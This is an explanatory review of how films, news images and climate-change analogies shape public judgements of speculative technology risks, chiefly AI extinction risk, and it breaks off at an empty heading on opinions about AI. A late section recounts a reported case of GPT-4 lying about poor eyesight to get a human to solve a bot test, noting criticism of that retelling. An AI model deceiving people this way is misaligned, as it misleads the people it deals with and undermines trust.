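# How Fiction and Comparisons with Climate Change Shape Public Views of Speculative Technology Risks

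## How people judge a technology risk that nobody has experienced

A speculative risk is a possible harm from a technology whose worst form has not occurred. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but there are no past cases from which to estimate the chance of losing control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People who fear this outcome expect companies to build AI systems that are more capable than humans and that act against human interests in ways no one can stop. At its worst, this would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The worst harms from human cloning, gene editing, autonomous weapons and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) are hard to estimate for the same reason. So are those of nuclear war, since the two bombs dropped in 1945 are a poor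 guide to a war fought with thousands.

People form opinions about technology risks they have never experienced. They draw on films and novels, and also on real crises that seem similar, above all climate change. Psychologists and communication researchers have described several ways in which a story or a comparison could alter a judgement of risk, but they worked most of them out on other subjects, including spelling, a presidential election, a murder in a shopping mall and electric circuits. Whether the same processes affect how people judge a danger like runaway AI is a separate empirical question.

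Risk assessment is a deliberate attempt, usually by experts or officials, to estimate the likelihood and severity of a harm. Risk perception is how likely and how bad people take a danger to be, and how much it worries them. The two are easy to tell apart for house fires but harder for speculative risks, because experts have no record of past cases either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or an equally severe and lasting loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, which implies that some of them gave very high figures. These answers are expert opinion, and it is debatable whether they amount to a risk assessment.

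The other distinction, within risk perception, is between concern, which is how much a danger worries someone, and judged likelihood, which is how probable that person thinks it is. A parent can worry a good deal about a kidnapping while knowing that it is very improbable. Kestin and Soares put a version of both questions to people attending a talk at Harvard in March 2026, where Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. They matched the answers that 89 people gave before and after the talk. Beforehand, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, yet 43% put the probability of catastrophe below 40%. At least a third of these respondents therefore wanted the world to give priority to something they thought would probably not happen. Calling something a priority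 is not quite the same as worrying about it, but it is closer to worry than to a probability estimate. The percentages are no guide to the public at large, because the respondents had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the speaker co-wrote the study. The gap between the two answers is still useful because a survey with questions only about "risk" would have missed it.

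After the talk and a moderated discussion that evening, 60% of those who had known little about the subject raised their probability estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. People new to a speculative risk seem to change their estimates easily, so a film or an apt comparison would probably affect them most.

### To illustrate, to argue, to dismiss

An analogy is a comparison that applies features of a familiar case, the source, to a less familiar one, the target. The source may be real, such as climate change, or invented, such as the robots of the *Terminator* films. People use analogies in different ways, and the dispute over autonomous weapons has examples of most of them. Political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, writing for Good Authority, describe how campaigners for a treaty ban call the weapons "killer robots" and news outlets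 put a picture of a *Terminator* machine at the top of articles about the treaty. Such a picture can be used only to show readers what sort of thing is under discussion, without any claim about how likely it is.

The phrase "killer robots" both illustrates and frames its subject. Framing means presenting a subject so that one aspect or interpretation stands out. Here it is the killing, whereas "autonomous weapons" would emphasize the engineering. A comparison becomes an argument when it is used to support a conclusion. The best-known example about AI is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023, which hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison indicates how high a priority the risk should be, but doesn't explain how AI would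 kill anyone.

Fiction can play the same role, though usually less openly. Someone who reasons that machines will turn on their makers because that is what machines do is using fictional evidence, which means treating a story's events, knowingly or not, as if they showed what would really happen. A scenario, by contrast, describes a course of future events to explore what could happen, and nobody offers it as a record of what did happen. Readers can use the same novel as fictional evidence or as a scenario.

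Some people dismiss warnings about a technology because of the fiction or comparisons behind them. Carpenter and Young report that those who favour developing autonomous weapons accuse the campaigners of scaremongering with notions from popular culture. The same reply is common in arguments about AI in general. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning. In one chain, two speakers argue that a century of fiction about robot takeovers has taught people to see a takeover as the logical next step, so public fear of AI reflects culture rather than a rational look at the risks. People also dismiss comparisons with real technologies. The collection also includes the argument that AI has frightening potential, especially in military use, but that the analogy with nuclear weapons is invalid.

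Dismissing a technology risk because people learned about it from fiction is a flawed argument, since a belief someone got from a film may still be true. But the argument assumes that stories change what people believe about such risks, and researchers can test that assumption.

### What comes easily to mind

The oldest explanation is availability, which means judging an event more probable because examples or images of it come easily to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, argued that this shortcut is often sensible because common events are generally easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads people when something other than frequency makes an event easy to recall.

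In their best-known demonstration, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third position. But it is much easier to think of words that begin with K than words with K in third place, and 105 of the 152 chose the first position for most of the letters. The median guess was that first-position words were twice as common. In another study, they gave people seven seconds to look at a grid of nine letters and estimate how many words they could build from it in two minutes. Across the grids, the average estimates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of words produced. So people can sense how easily examples would come to mind without producing them, as the theory requires.

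People's estimates of speculative risks can't be checked against a correct answer. At the end of their article, Tversky and Kahneman discussed events so unique that the past seems no help in judging them. They suggested that people judge such an event by trying to construct a scenario that leads to it from the present. If nothing reasonable comes to mind, they deem the event impossible or very unlikely. If one compelling scenario does, the event looks probable. A film gives its viewers a finished scenario, with pictures. Tversky and Kahneman made this connection themselves, remarking that many readers must have noticed that an accidental nuclear war seemed more likely after they saw a film that vividly portrayed one. They based this remark on common experience, not an experiment, and likened the effect to the temporary rise in the felt chance of an accident after one passes an overturned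 car.

They also thought that a compelling scenario narrows the mind. Once a person has interpreted an uncertain situation in one way, other ways of seeing it become harder to find, especially those that end differently. Applied to AI this gives a less obvious prediction: a lifetime of films about robot armies might raise the judged likelihood of a robot uprising and leave people slower to think of duller routes to the same loss of control, such as institutions gradually handing decisions to software. (Vivid detail causes a further problem, the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a detailed story as more probable than a plain event contained in it.)

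Earlier studies had shown that people who explain how a hypothetical event might come about then think it more likely. This was usually attributed to explaining creating causal links in the mind. John Carroll suspected that imagining the event was enough, and tested this in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978). Before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated Carter's chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a prestigious post-season match, but the two groups' predictions of the team's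 win-loss record did not differ. In both experiments, Carroll asked some students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it. This made no difference, which favours availability over the causal-links account.

Imagining an outcome changed the forecast of one striking event but not the numerical forecast of the season record. Carroll's students were also judging familiar events with two plausible results. Predicting an election that either man could win is very different from predicting the end of human control over machines.

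*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) reviews later studies in Carroll's line. In one, people who imagined being arrested for a crime, or winning a contest, came to believe more firmly that it could happen to them. In the same research, homeowners who pictured themselves enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe, so imagining affected behaviour as well as belief. But when an event is hard to picture, trying to imagine it can make it seem less likely, as the paper's title indicates, apparently because people take the difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. A misaligned objective in a data centre is harder to picture than a humanoid robot with a gun, so asking people to imagine it might leave them less worried than before.

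### Feeling in place of an estimate

Unlike availability, which is a theory about thoughts, the affect heuristic concerns feelings. When asked how dangerous something is, people consult how they feel about it and report that as their estimate. Nuclear power was an early test case. In *The Role of Affect and Worldviews as Orienting Dispositions*, Peters and Slovic found that the emotionally charged images people associated with nuclear power strongly predicted how risky they thought it was. Worldviews also predicted perceived risk, and each factor added predictive power beyond the other.

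The main evidence is that the riskier a technology seems to people, the less useful it seems. In reality, risk and benefit are often unrelated or go together, since a technology with high risks and no benefits has little reason to exist. Finucane et al. (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, reasoned that people base both ratings on whether they like or dislike the technology. They found that the inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit grew stronger when people had to answer in a hurry. In a second experiment, they gave people information meant to make a technology more or less likeable, and this shifted judgements of both risk and benefit.

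Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated that second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risk and benefit of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read passages about only one of these qualities, and then rated both again. Reading that a technology was high-risk lowered its benefit rating by about a point, and reading that it was low-risk raised that rating by about three quarters of a point. Reading that a technology was highly beneficial lowered its risk rating by roughly 0.6, but reading that it was not very useful did not raise its risk rating.

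That exception counts slightly against the theory, because a general dislike should have raised the risk rating as well. Efendic and colleagues acknowledge a larger problem, which is that neither they nor Finucane's group showed that feeling connected the two ratings, and a more intellectual inference ("dangerous things tend to be bad things") could produce the same results. The participants also didn't watch films, so the finding that can fairly be applied to fiction is that a message about a technology's risks affects judgements of its benefits, and vice versa. If a frightening film works this way, its viewers should come to think AI is less useful as well as more dangerous, even if the film doesn't mention usefulness.

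### Absorption in a story

Both of these accounts apply to photographs and news items as well as stories, but the theory of narrative transportation is specifically about stories. Transportation means absorption in a story, with attention, feelings and mental images all focused on its events. Psychologists think it makes people less inclined to argue with what the story implies. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) gave further reasons why it might persuade. Being absorbed in a story resembles direct experience, which strongly shapes attitudes, and absorbed readers become attached to the characters and care what happens to them.

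For their original experiments, Green and Brock used a nine-page account, taken from a nonfiction bestseller, of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death in a shopping mall. They told some of their 97 students that it was a newspaper report and the others that it was a short story from a fiction magazine. The students reported how absorbed they had been and answered questions on matters the story implied but did not state, including how often someone is stabbed to death in the United States and how likely such a killing is at a mall in Ohio. The study is unusually relevant here because it measured judgments of likelihood as well as attitudes. The more absorbed half of the readers gave higher frequency estimates, scoring 11.35 against 10.26 on an index combining two questions with eight answer options each. The difference was modest and only just reached statistical significance.

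Readers were as absorbed by the story when it was labelled "fiction" as when it was labelled "news", and their beliefs were similar. When Green and Brock looked only at students who correctly recalled which version they had been given, those who thought the story was invented gave higher estimates of violence than those who thought it was true. This did not happen in the second experiment, where readers of the supposed news report held beliefs closer to the story on two other topics. Labelling a story as fiction therefore probably does little to reduce its influence on readers' beliefs.

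In the second experiment, with 69 students, Green and Brock asked readers to reread the text and circle anything that seemed false. The absorbed readers circled about four things on average, and the others more than ten. This fits the idea that absorption makes readers less likely to object, though finding a story believable may instead be what lets people get absorbed in it. Green and Brock tried to determine which causes which. In a side study, they measured 50 people's beliefs weeks in advance and found that those beliefs did not predict who would be absorbed. In a final experiment, with 258 participants and a different story, instructions designed to reduce absorption also reduced agreement with what the story implied.

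Researchers have since revised the theory's early claim that readers leave the real world behind. In *Narrative Transportation*, Green and Appel (2024) write that attention rises and falls over the course of a story, and that absorbed people think more about themselves and the real world. They add that a reader whose own experience contradicts the story may turn critical and stop being absorbed. Almost everyone has come home safely from a mall and can set that experience against a story about danger there, but nobody has lived alongside a superhuman AI, so viewers have no comparable experience to interrupt a film about one.

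### Years of exposure

Cultivation theory holds that long exposure to recurring media portrayals gradually shapes beliefs about the real world. This takes years, whereas transportation into a story happens in an evening. The theory has no founding experiment, because researchers can't randomly assign people to watch television for a decade. George Gerbner and his colleagues developed it in the 1970s from surveys comparing heavy and light viewers of television. Television drama contained far more violence than ordinary American life, and heavy viewers tended to give answers closer to what television showed, for instance about their own chances of encountering violence.

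Heavy and light viewers also differ in other ways, such as age, income and time spent at home, which could explain some or all of the gap. Gerbner's group also treated television as one system with a common message. Later researchers found it more useful to study single genres, and some proposed that a genre influences viewers through transportation, as they become absorbed in one story after another. If so, regular viewers of science fiction should come to share whatever outlook the genre repeats, which need not be fear. If the stories mostly show a technology working and dwell on how marvellous it is, viewers could become more favourable to it and more confident that it will arrive.

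### What an analogy carries across

The mechanisms so far would apply to climate change as a vivid or frightening subject, but they do not explain what happens when someone says that AI is *like* climate change. The standard account of how analogies work is structure-mapping, which Dedre Gentner set out in *Structure‐Mapping* (1983). Gentner's central claim is that an analogy transfers the relations between things rather than their attributes.

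Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, explain how analogy works with the old comparison of the atom to the solar system. The hearer first pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons. Any relation between the sun and the planets then becomes a candidate for the nucleus and the electrons. For example, planets revolve around the sun, so the hearer infers that electrons revolve around the nucleus. The hearer does not carry over the sun's yellow color, because it is an attribute of a single object.

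When people compare an atom to the solar system, they carry over only some relations. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but people carry over only the difference in mass. Gentner explains this by systematicity, the preference for relations that belong to a connected system, especially a causal one. Mass belongs to such a system because, together with distance, it determines the attracting force (F = Gmm′/R², where m and m′ are the two masses, R is the distance between them and G is a constant). The atom has a corresponding law, with electric charge in place of mass. People leave out the difference in temperature because it isn't connected to any other relation in the comparison.

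Gentner and Gentner tested whether people reason with an analogy or only borrow its words. They compared two analogies for electricity, one with water flowing through pipes and the other with crowds of moving people. If people draw inferences from analogies, those who hold different ones should succeed and fail on different problems. The two analogies did help with different kinds of circuit.

A comparison between AI and climate change could carry over a system of relations in which companies profit from an activity, and the harm falls on everyone and builds up while governments hesitate. Heat and melting ice would not carry over. The hearer then extends the comparison, inferring that AI may need a treaty because emissions do, or that scientists may agree about AI because they broadly agree about warming. The second inference would be a mistake, given how widely AI researchers' own estimates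 range. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, stresses that such inferences are not guaranteed to be true, and that people have to check them against what they know of the target. People know very little about a speculative risk, so a poor inference has a good chance of surviving the check.

Gentner also describes an experiment on when people think of an analogy. Participants had to make a persuasive case about a situation that matched the plot of a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% of them drew on the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when only the underlying structure matched. A walking military robot should therefore remind people of *The Terminator* without prompting, while trading software that escapes its operators' control may not remind them of any film. Climate change looks nothing like AI, so most people will probably compare the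 two only after someone else has done so.

### Filing a danger under fiction

The mechanisms described so far would let fiction raise the judged likelihood of a danger, but fiction can also lower it. A person hears that AI might escape human control, recognises the plot, and concludes that the danger is as fictional as vampires and time travel. The familiarity that ought to make the danger easier to call to mind instead makes it seem unreal. Calling a risk science fiction in order to dismiss it encourages listeners to reason this way.

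Green and Brock mention early evidence that people store facts from a story separately from their knowledge of the world. But they also cite a 1991 study by Richard Gerrig and Deborah Prentice, in which readers seemed to absorb even false claims from a story, such as that mental illness is contagious. Which of these happens may depend on how realistic the story seems. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, a study of 152 undergraduates who read about a gay man's return to his college fraternity, those who found the story more realistic were also more absorbed in it. Many viewers may find a story about time-travelling assassins unrealistic and dismiss the idea of dangerous AI along with it.

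Discounting works only if people remember where they got the idea. In Green and Brock's first experiment, about a third of the students could not correctly say whether they had been given fact or fiction, minutes after reading a notice about it in bold type. Science fiction is easier to recognize as fiction, with its spaceships and film stars, so people may remember the source for longer. Discounting seems to have happened in at least one real case, when some viewers of the climate-disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* judged extreme climate events less likely after seeing it than before.

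### What each mechanism predicts

The table shows how each mechanism should affect concern and judged likelihood, and gives a further sign that would help distinguish it from the others. Some entries are inferences from the theories, because not all of the theories were written with these two measures in mind.

| Mechanism | Concern | Judged likelihood | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Changes only as a result of the change in likelihood | Rises for the outcome the story shows; may fall for one that is hard to picture | The effect fades within days or weeks |
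| Affect heuristic | Rises after a frightening story, falls after an appealing one | Moves the same way as concern | Judged benefits move the opposite way |
| Narrative transportation | Rises, mainly among absorbed viewers | Rises, mainly among absorbed viewers | Few objections to the story; a "fiction" label changes little |
| Cultivation | Higher among regular viewers, if the genre dwells on danger | Higher among regular viewers, if the genre shows the event often | A single film makes little difference |
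| Structure-mapping | Changes only if the hearer draws a new inference | Rises or falls with how the source case turned out | People borrow causes and remedies from the source |
| Discounting as fiction | Stays put or falls | Falls | Strongest when people notice that the idea comes from a film |

Several of these processes can operate in the same person. A viewer may leave the cinema frightened but also persuaded that such things happen only in films, so their concern about the risk rises while their estimate of its likelihood falls. If a study averages both measures into a single "risk" score, the two changes could cancel out and look like no effect.

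## What films, novels and news images show of dangerous technology

Cultivation theory predicts that regular viewers absorb whatever a genre keeps repeating, so its predictions depend on what stories about dangerous technology contain. Researchers have mainly studied stories about AI. Some sorted them by theme, and others counted what happens in them.

### Hopes that turn into fears

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 fictional and non-fictional works about AI and groups its findings into four hopes, each paired with a fear.

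| Hope | Parallel fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people no longer need each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against its makers |

Control links each hope to its fear. A robot army gives its owner power over other people until the robots stop obeying. Of the four fears, only uprising resembles the loss of control that worries people who see AI as an existential risk. The other three can come true even when the machines do exactly what their owners want. A classification like this cannot show how common each theme is, so uprising could easily be more prominent in films than its one row suggests.

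The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) presents the conclusions of four workshops on "AI narratives". The Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, ran the project with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, and more than 150 researchers, journalists, policymakers and others attended. They thought that popular portrayals in the English-speaking West tend to be either wildly optimistic or melodramatically bleak, and usually give AI a human body. These are expert impressions rather than counts. Participants also heard about a text analysis of a collection of over 100,000 film subtitles, which identified control, or the loss of it, as a recurring motif in films about AI.

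These patterns may not hold elsewhere. Japanese fiction also tends to give AI a body, but the Royal Society notes that the machine is more often a friend or a tool, like the robot boy Astro Boy. SocietyByte's *Threat, liberation and relationship* (2024) summarises research on AI films from 1970 to 2020, but that research covered only Western films.

### Why fictional machines go wrong

The largest count comes from *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a robotics paper on using science fiction to try to improve how robots behave. A large language model tagged the causes of bad decisions by an AI or robot in 13,058 moments from 783 works. The most common tag was misinterpretation of directives (14.8%), followed by utilitarian calculation, such as sacrificing a few people to save many (14.6%), conflicting goals (11.9%) and questionable risk assessment (11.3%). Self-preservation accounted for only 5.1%.

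Fictional machines go wrong by misreading their orders far more often than by fighting for their own survival. That is closer to what AI safety researchers worry about than the genre's reputation suggests. But the tags are rough, so the smaller percentages mean little. The model used "lacks empathy" and "lack of empathy" as separate causes, for example. The count also gives a famous film and a forgotten novel equal weight if they contain the same number of moments, whereas cultivation depends on what people have watched.

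Other studies found variety in fictional AI because they looked for it. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, worked with critics and writers to choose 115 fictional AI systems and code each on nine elements. The systems fell into four types: human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles, and infrastructure. The systems were chosen partly for their diversity of intelligence, so the study shows the range of fictional AI but not what a typical viewer sees. Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023), in *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence*, searched almost 100 recent works for themes that matter to near-term policy but are missing from killer-robot stories. They concentrated on short stories, which have far smaller audiences than films.

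Experts remember a much narrower set of examples. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb and colleagues interviewed experts about the stories that shape public opinion. The experts mentioned *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Pintér (2026), in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of the English-language research, compares this with the variety that Osawa's group found and suggests that either the experts overlook the variety or the media pick out a few typical examples and drown out the rest.

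### What a plot needs

The same features recur for practical reasons. Films need visible characters, and audiences find human ones easiest to follow, so the simplest way to put a machine into a story is to have an actor play it. Hermann (2021) argues in *Artificial intelligence in fiction* that writers start with the drama they want and invent whatever AI it requires, so people who treat films as forecasts get the causation backwards. In *Ex Machina*, a robot called Ava makes a young programmer fall in love with her and then escapes. The director cast an actress and gave Ava a human face because the film works only if the audience half-forgets that she is a machine, not because anyone involved was predicting what robots would look like.

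A plot also needs conflict. A story about a perfect world is dull, which the Royal Society gives as one reason bleak futures are easier to sell. To make money, studios approve new films based on the success of old ones, which reinforces the habit. The conflict needs an opponent, too. In *The Terminator*, the real threat is Skynet, a military computer system that is hard to film. Boyd remarks in *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom* that audiences instead remember the machine with Arnold Schwarzenegger's face.

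Boyd, a science fiction author, also counted how such films end. Of 157 films, he classed 81 as "threat averted", meaning the AI becomes dangerous but someone stops it. Another 56 had no AI catastrophe, and in 20 the machines won for good, leaving humanity extinct, enslaved or permanently subordinate. By this count, humans win in about four out of five films in which AI is a serious threat. The figures are only illustrative, because Boyd doesn't explain how he chose the films, and his article gives the total as 61 in one place and 157 in another. He also lists no films in his category for threats that are still active at the end, and he classes the first *Terminator* as averted even though its war is still to come.

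Boyd's explanation for the endings is convincing all the same. Most films have to resolve the crisis within a couple of hours, preferably without ruling out a sequel. The heroes therefore blow up the facility or upload a virus, which requires a machine that is in one place and has an off switch. If his proportions are even roughly right, cultivation theory doesn't predict that regular viewers will expect doom. It predicts that they will expect AI to attack and people to stop it, which could raise concern while leaving the judged likelihood of an actual catastrophe low. (The pull towards satisfying plots can distort experts' forecasts too, an error known as good-story bias.)

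### What the stories leave out

Some problems with technology are hard to turn into plots. The Royal Society names the robustness of digital infrastructure, the accuracy and bias of automated decisions, and privacy. Work is a partial exception, since many stories show robots replacing people, but few show the slower effects of new kinds of business. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, three tags for biased data or algorithms together made up no more than 0.5% of the moments. To this list Hermann adds surveillance, the scoring of citizens by governments and companies, and the badly paid people who label data and view violent material so that AI systems can work. People are behind all of these harms, but a film about a machine with a will of its own tends to hide the people who built it and profit from it.

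Hermann goes further and considers the autonomous machine itself a distraction from real risks. This is a judgement about the technology rather than a finding about films, and many of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 disagree with it. People who take the loss of human control seriously object instead that films show it happening in the wrong way. They think control could be lost to a system that exists in many copies, bears nobody any ill will and gains authority because it is useful, which would be hard to dramatise.

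Hermann doesn't want film-makers to correct any of this, because she thinks the films were never about AI. The robot boy in Steven Spielberg's *A.I.*, whose human family abandons him, stands for a child's fear of losing its mother. VIKI, the computer in *I, Robot* that decides to sacrifice some people for the good of the species, is a criticism of utilitarian thinking. HAL can represent any organisation that blames human error because it can't admit its own faults. Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, are a plot device, and they produce good stories because they fail. Hermann supports these readings with examples and other critics' work, and they are plausible, but they describe what a film can mean to a careful viewer. A teenager may come away from *I, Robot* thinking that computers might seize power without noticing the criticism of utilitarianism.

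### The Terminator in the news

People can know the Terminator without having seen any of the films. *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Science-Fiction* (Hermann, 2020) cites a 2019 survey by the German Informatics Society in which 76% of respondents recognised the name, more than any other fictional AI. News is one way the image spreads. According to the Royal Society, the Terminator is the "image of choice" for many British news outlets in stories about AI safety. Editors who are short of time and dependent on advertising choose from a small stock of familiar, sensational pictures.

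Campaigners have mixed feelings about images of hostile robots. Emilia Javorsky directs the Futures program at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI and other large-scale threats. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she recalls that at first "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". She objects that the picture suggests a scheming, hostile machine, while real systems have no malevolence. The institute now sponsors competitions for more hopeful stories. The Terminator better suits the campaign against "killer robots", because autonomous weapons are machines for killing people. The fear about advanced AI is that software might do great harm without any hostility, so a picture of a hostile robot misleads readers about the cause.

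Nuclear power had its own dominant image, the mushroom cloud. Veterans of the nuclear debate told the Royal Society's workshops that the image shaped early arguments about the technology, and some thought the fear had helped to build a safety culture among the people who worked on it. The mushroom cloud was a real event, whereas the Terminator shown above a news story comes from a film and appears where readers expect a factual photograph.

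Educational films borrow from fiction too. Hermann criticises *Ghost in the Machine*, a 2019 documentary about machine consciousness in which a child actor plays an AI that tries to trick a researcher into letting it out. The Leverhulme Centre, one of the two institutions behind the film, had helped run the project on AI narratives.

Pintér summarises several studies of the press. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and found that the association between AI and science fiction peaked in the early 1990s. Pintér guesses that *Terminator 2*, released in 1991, was responsible. Melanie Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues (2025) examined pictures of AI in the German media and found clichéd, human-like machines drawn from science fiction. The text around such pictures may be much calmer, since a 2023 review of research found that written news about AI was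 mostly positive and treated it as an economic subject. Nathaniel Ming Curran and colleagues compared reports of the 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and found that the Chinese press presented the program as less of a threat than the American press did. They put this down partly to China's lack of a tradition of apocalyptic AI stories, though the two countries' newspapers differ in many other ways.

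Leidecker-Sandmann's group also argues that such pictures distort what the public believes about AI, but a study of pictures cannot establish that because it does not examine readers. Similarly, counts and classifications of films show what people could have absorbed, but not whether anyone's view changed. *The Representation of Artificial Intelligence Characters in Cinema* (2026), which compares four films from *Blade Runner* to *Ex Machina*, is unusually clear that it does not try to measure effects on audiences. Testing whether the pictures change people's views requires an experiment, such as one that used images of Skynet and of Ultron, the AI villain of an *Avengers* film.

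### Are the stories about machines or about people?

*Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter's essay for Quanta Magazine, argues that tales of AI that wants to survive and manipulates people reveal more about the people who tell them than about language models. It opens with a story presented as fact. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had failed an online test meant to keep out robots, so it hired a human worker to pass the test and claimed to have poor eyesight when the worker grew suspicious. Gefter calls Harari's version "wildly misleading" and compares it with the transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the experiment.

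Other critics have made broader versions of this argument. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, attributes the idea of AI as an existential risk to reading fiction literally, and considers this habit harmful in an industry that carries on as before despite the climate catastrophe. *AI science fiction and the need for a human centric approach* (Elephant in the Lab, 2024), also by Hermann, quotes the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson: "Science itself is the artificial intelligence we fear will take over." On this view, people fear large, impersonal institutions but picture them as robots.

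The opposite view appeared in September 2026, when the American radio network NPR discussed killer AI in films. Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026), in *Cineplexity*, said the films feel "more real than ever", and the headline credited Hollywood with having seen it coming. This feeling could affect how people judge the risk, even though it isn't evidence that the films were right. Viewers who no longer find the films far-fetched have less reason to dismiss the danger as fiction.

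Gefter's example shows how easily a laboratory test can be retold as a story about one character deceiving another. But correcting one anecdote does not establish how AI systems behave, and neither does finding a metaphor in a film. A story can express its author's fear of bureaucracy and also describe a way a computer could fail. Misread orders are common in science fiction, which suggests that many stories do both, perhaps because a wish granted too literally made a good plot long before computers existed.

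Stories about machines may also affect how the machines behave, though both sides assume they don't. Scientific American describes research at the MIT Media Lab in which people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative set off a hostile feedback loop, and the chatbot came to behave as they expected.

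## What surveys and interviews find about science fiction audiences

Some researchers use surveys to measure how much science fiction people watch and check whether heavy viewers hold different opinions from everyone else. They also interview much smaller groups, who can explain what a film has to do with their opinions. In most of the surveys, heavy viewers are not the most hostile to the technologies science fiction shows, and in some they are the most enthusiastic. If science fiction mainly spread fear, we would expect heavy viewers to be the most hostile.

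### Support for technologies nobody has built

Mind uploading would copy a person's consciousness into a computer, and terraforming would make another planet fit to live on. Neither is close to possible, so most people know them from fiction or speculative news stories. In February 2024, the survey firm Qualtrics asked 1,015 American adults how much they supported developing each technology (from 0 to 4) and how likely they thought humans were to develop it (from 0 to 3). Respondents also reported how often they watched science fiction, how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt while watching, and how closely they followed news about science and technology.

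Each of these media habits was scored from 0 to 3. The table shows how much higher people's answers were for each extra point, after adjustment for the other habits and for age, sex, education, politics and similar factors.

| Answer | Watching science fiction | Absorption in it | Following science news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for mind uploading | +0.27 | No clear link | +0.42 |
| Support for terraforming | No clear link | +0.20 | +0.41 |
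| Mind uploading is likely | No clear link | +0.09 | +0.29 |
| Terraforming is likely | No clear link | +0.16 | +0.29 |

The first column leaves out any link between viewing and opinion that runs through absorption. When that link is included, each extra point of viewing was associated with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading and 0.16 points more for terraforming. The most frequent viewers were therefore almost a point more favourable to mind uploading than people who rarely or never watched, and about half a point more favourable to terraforming. Total television and film viewing made no difference to people's answers, which suggests that genre matters more than hours watched.

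Absorption was linked to three of the four answers, as narrative transportation theory would predict. But people who rarely watched science fiction automatically scored zero for absorption, so the measure partly reflects whether someone watches the genre at all. The likelihood questions concern the chance that someone will build the technology, not the chance that it will do harm, so a person could think mind uploading both likely and dreadful.

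Surveys on real technologies have produced similar results. Matthew Nisbet and Robert Goidel linked science fiction viewing with support for therapeutic cloning, in which scientists clone embryos to obtain stem cells, and James Bingaman and colleagues linked it with support for robotic space probes. But Wyatt Dawson and colleagues found no significant link with support for gene editing, and Young and Carpenter found that heavy viewers had more reservations about robotics.

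### More risk and more benefit

Support for a technology doesn't show whether people expect it to cause harm, because someone can support it and still expect problems. In a YouGov survey in the winter of 2016–17, 1,600 American adults rated how likely human gene editing was to bring benefits, such as curing diseases, and harms, such as unintended health problems, discrimination and a wider gap between rich and poor. Those who paid more attention to science fiction films and programmes thought both the harms and the benefits were more likely.

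This is hard to explain with the affect heuristic, under which the two ratings should have moved in opposite directions. Cultivation fits better, if viewers see the technology both succeed and go wrong. Peter Weingart and colleagues found that science was dangerous in 60% of more than 200 films and went out of control in 35%, so in many of the films it did not. News coverage of gene editing tended to be favourable, and people who followed science news did not rate the harms significantly higher. Fiction may therefore have given its audience worries they would not have picked up from the news.

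The same respondents also said whether gene editing "messes with nature", lets humans play God and involves too many unknowns to be safe. Their answers mix worry with moral disapproval, but are closer to a measure of concern than of judged likelihood. Attention to science fiction had no overall link with these answers. Conservatives usually objected more than liberals, but the gap was narrower among people who paid a lot of attention to science fiction, because conservatives in that group objected less and liberals objected more. Cultivation researchers call this convergence mainstreaming. The gap did not narrow in the same way between religious and non-religious people, or between those who deferred to scientists and those who did not.

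### Opinions about AI

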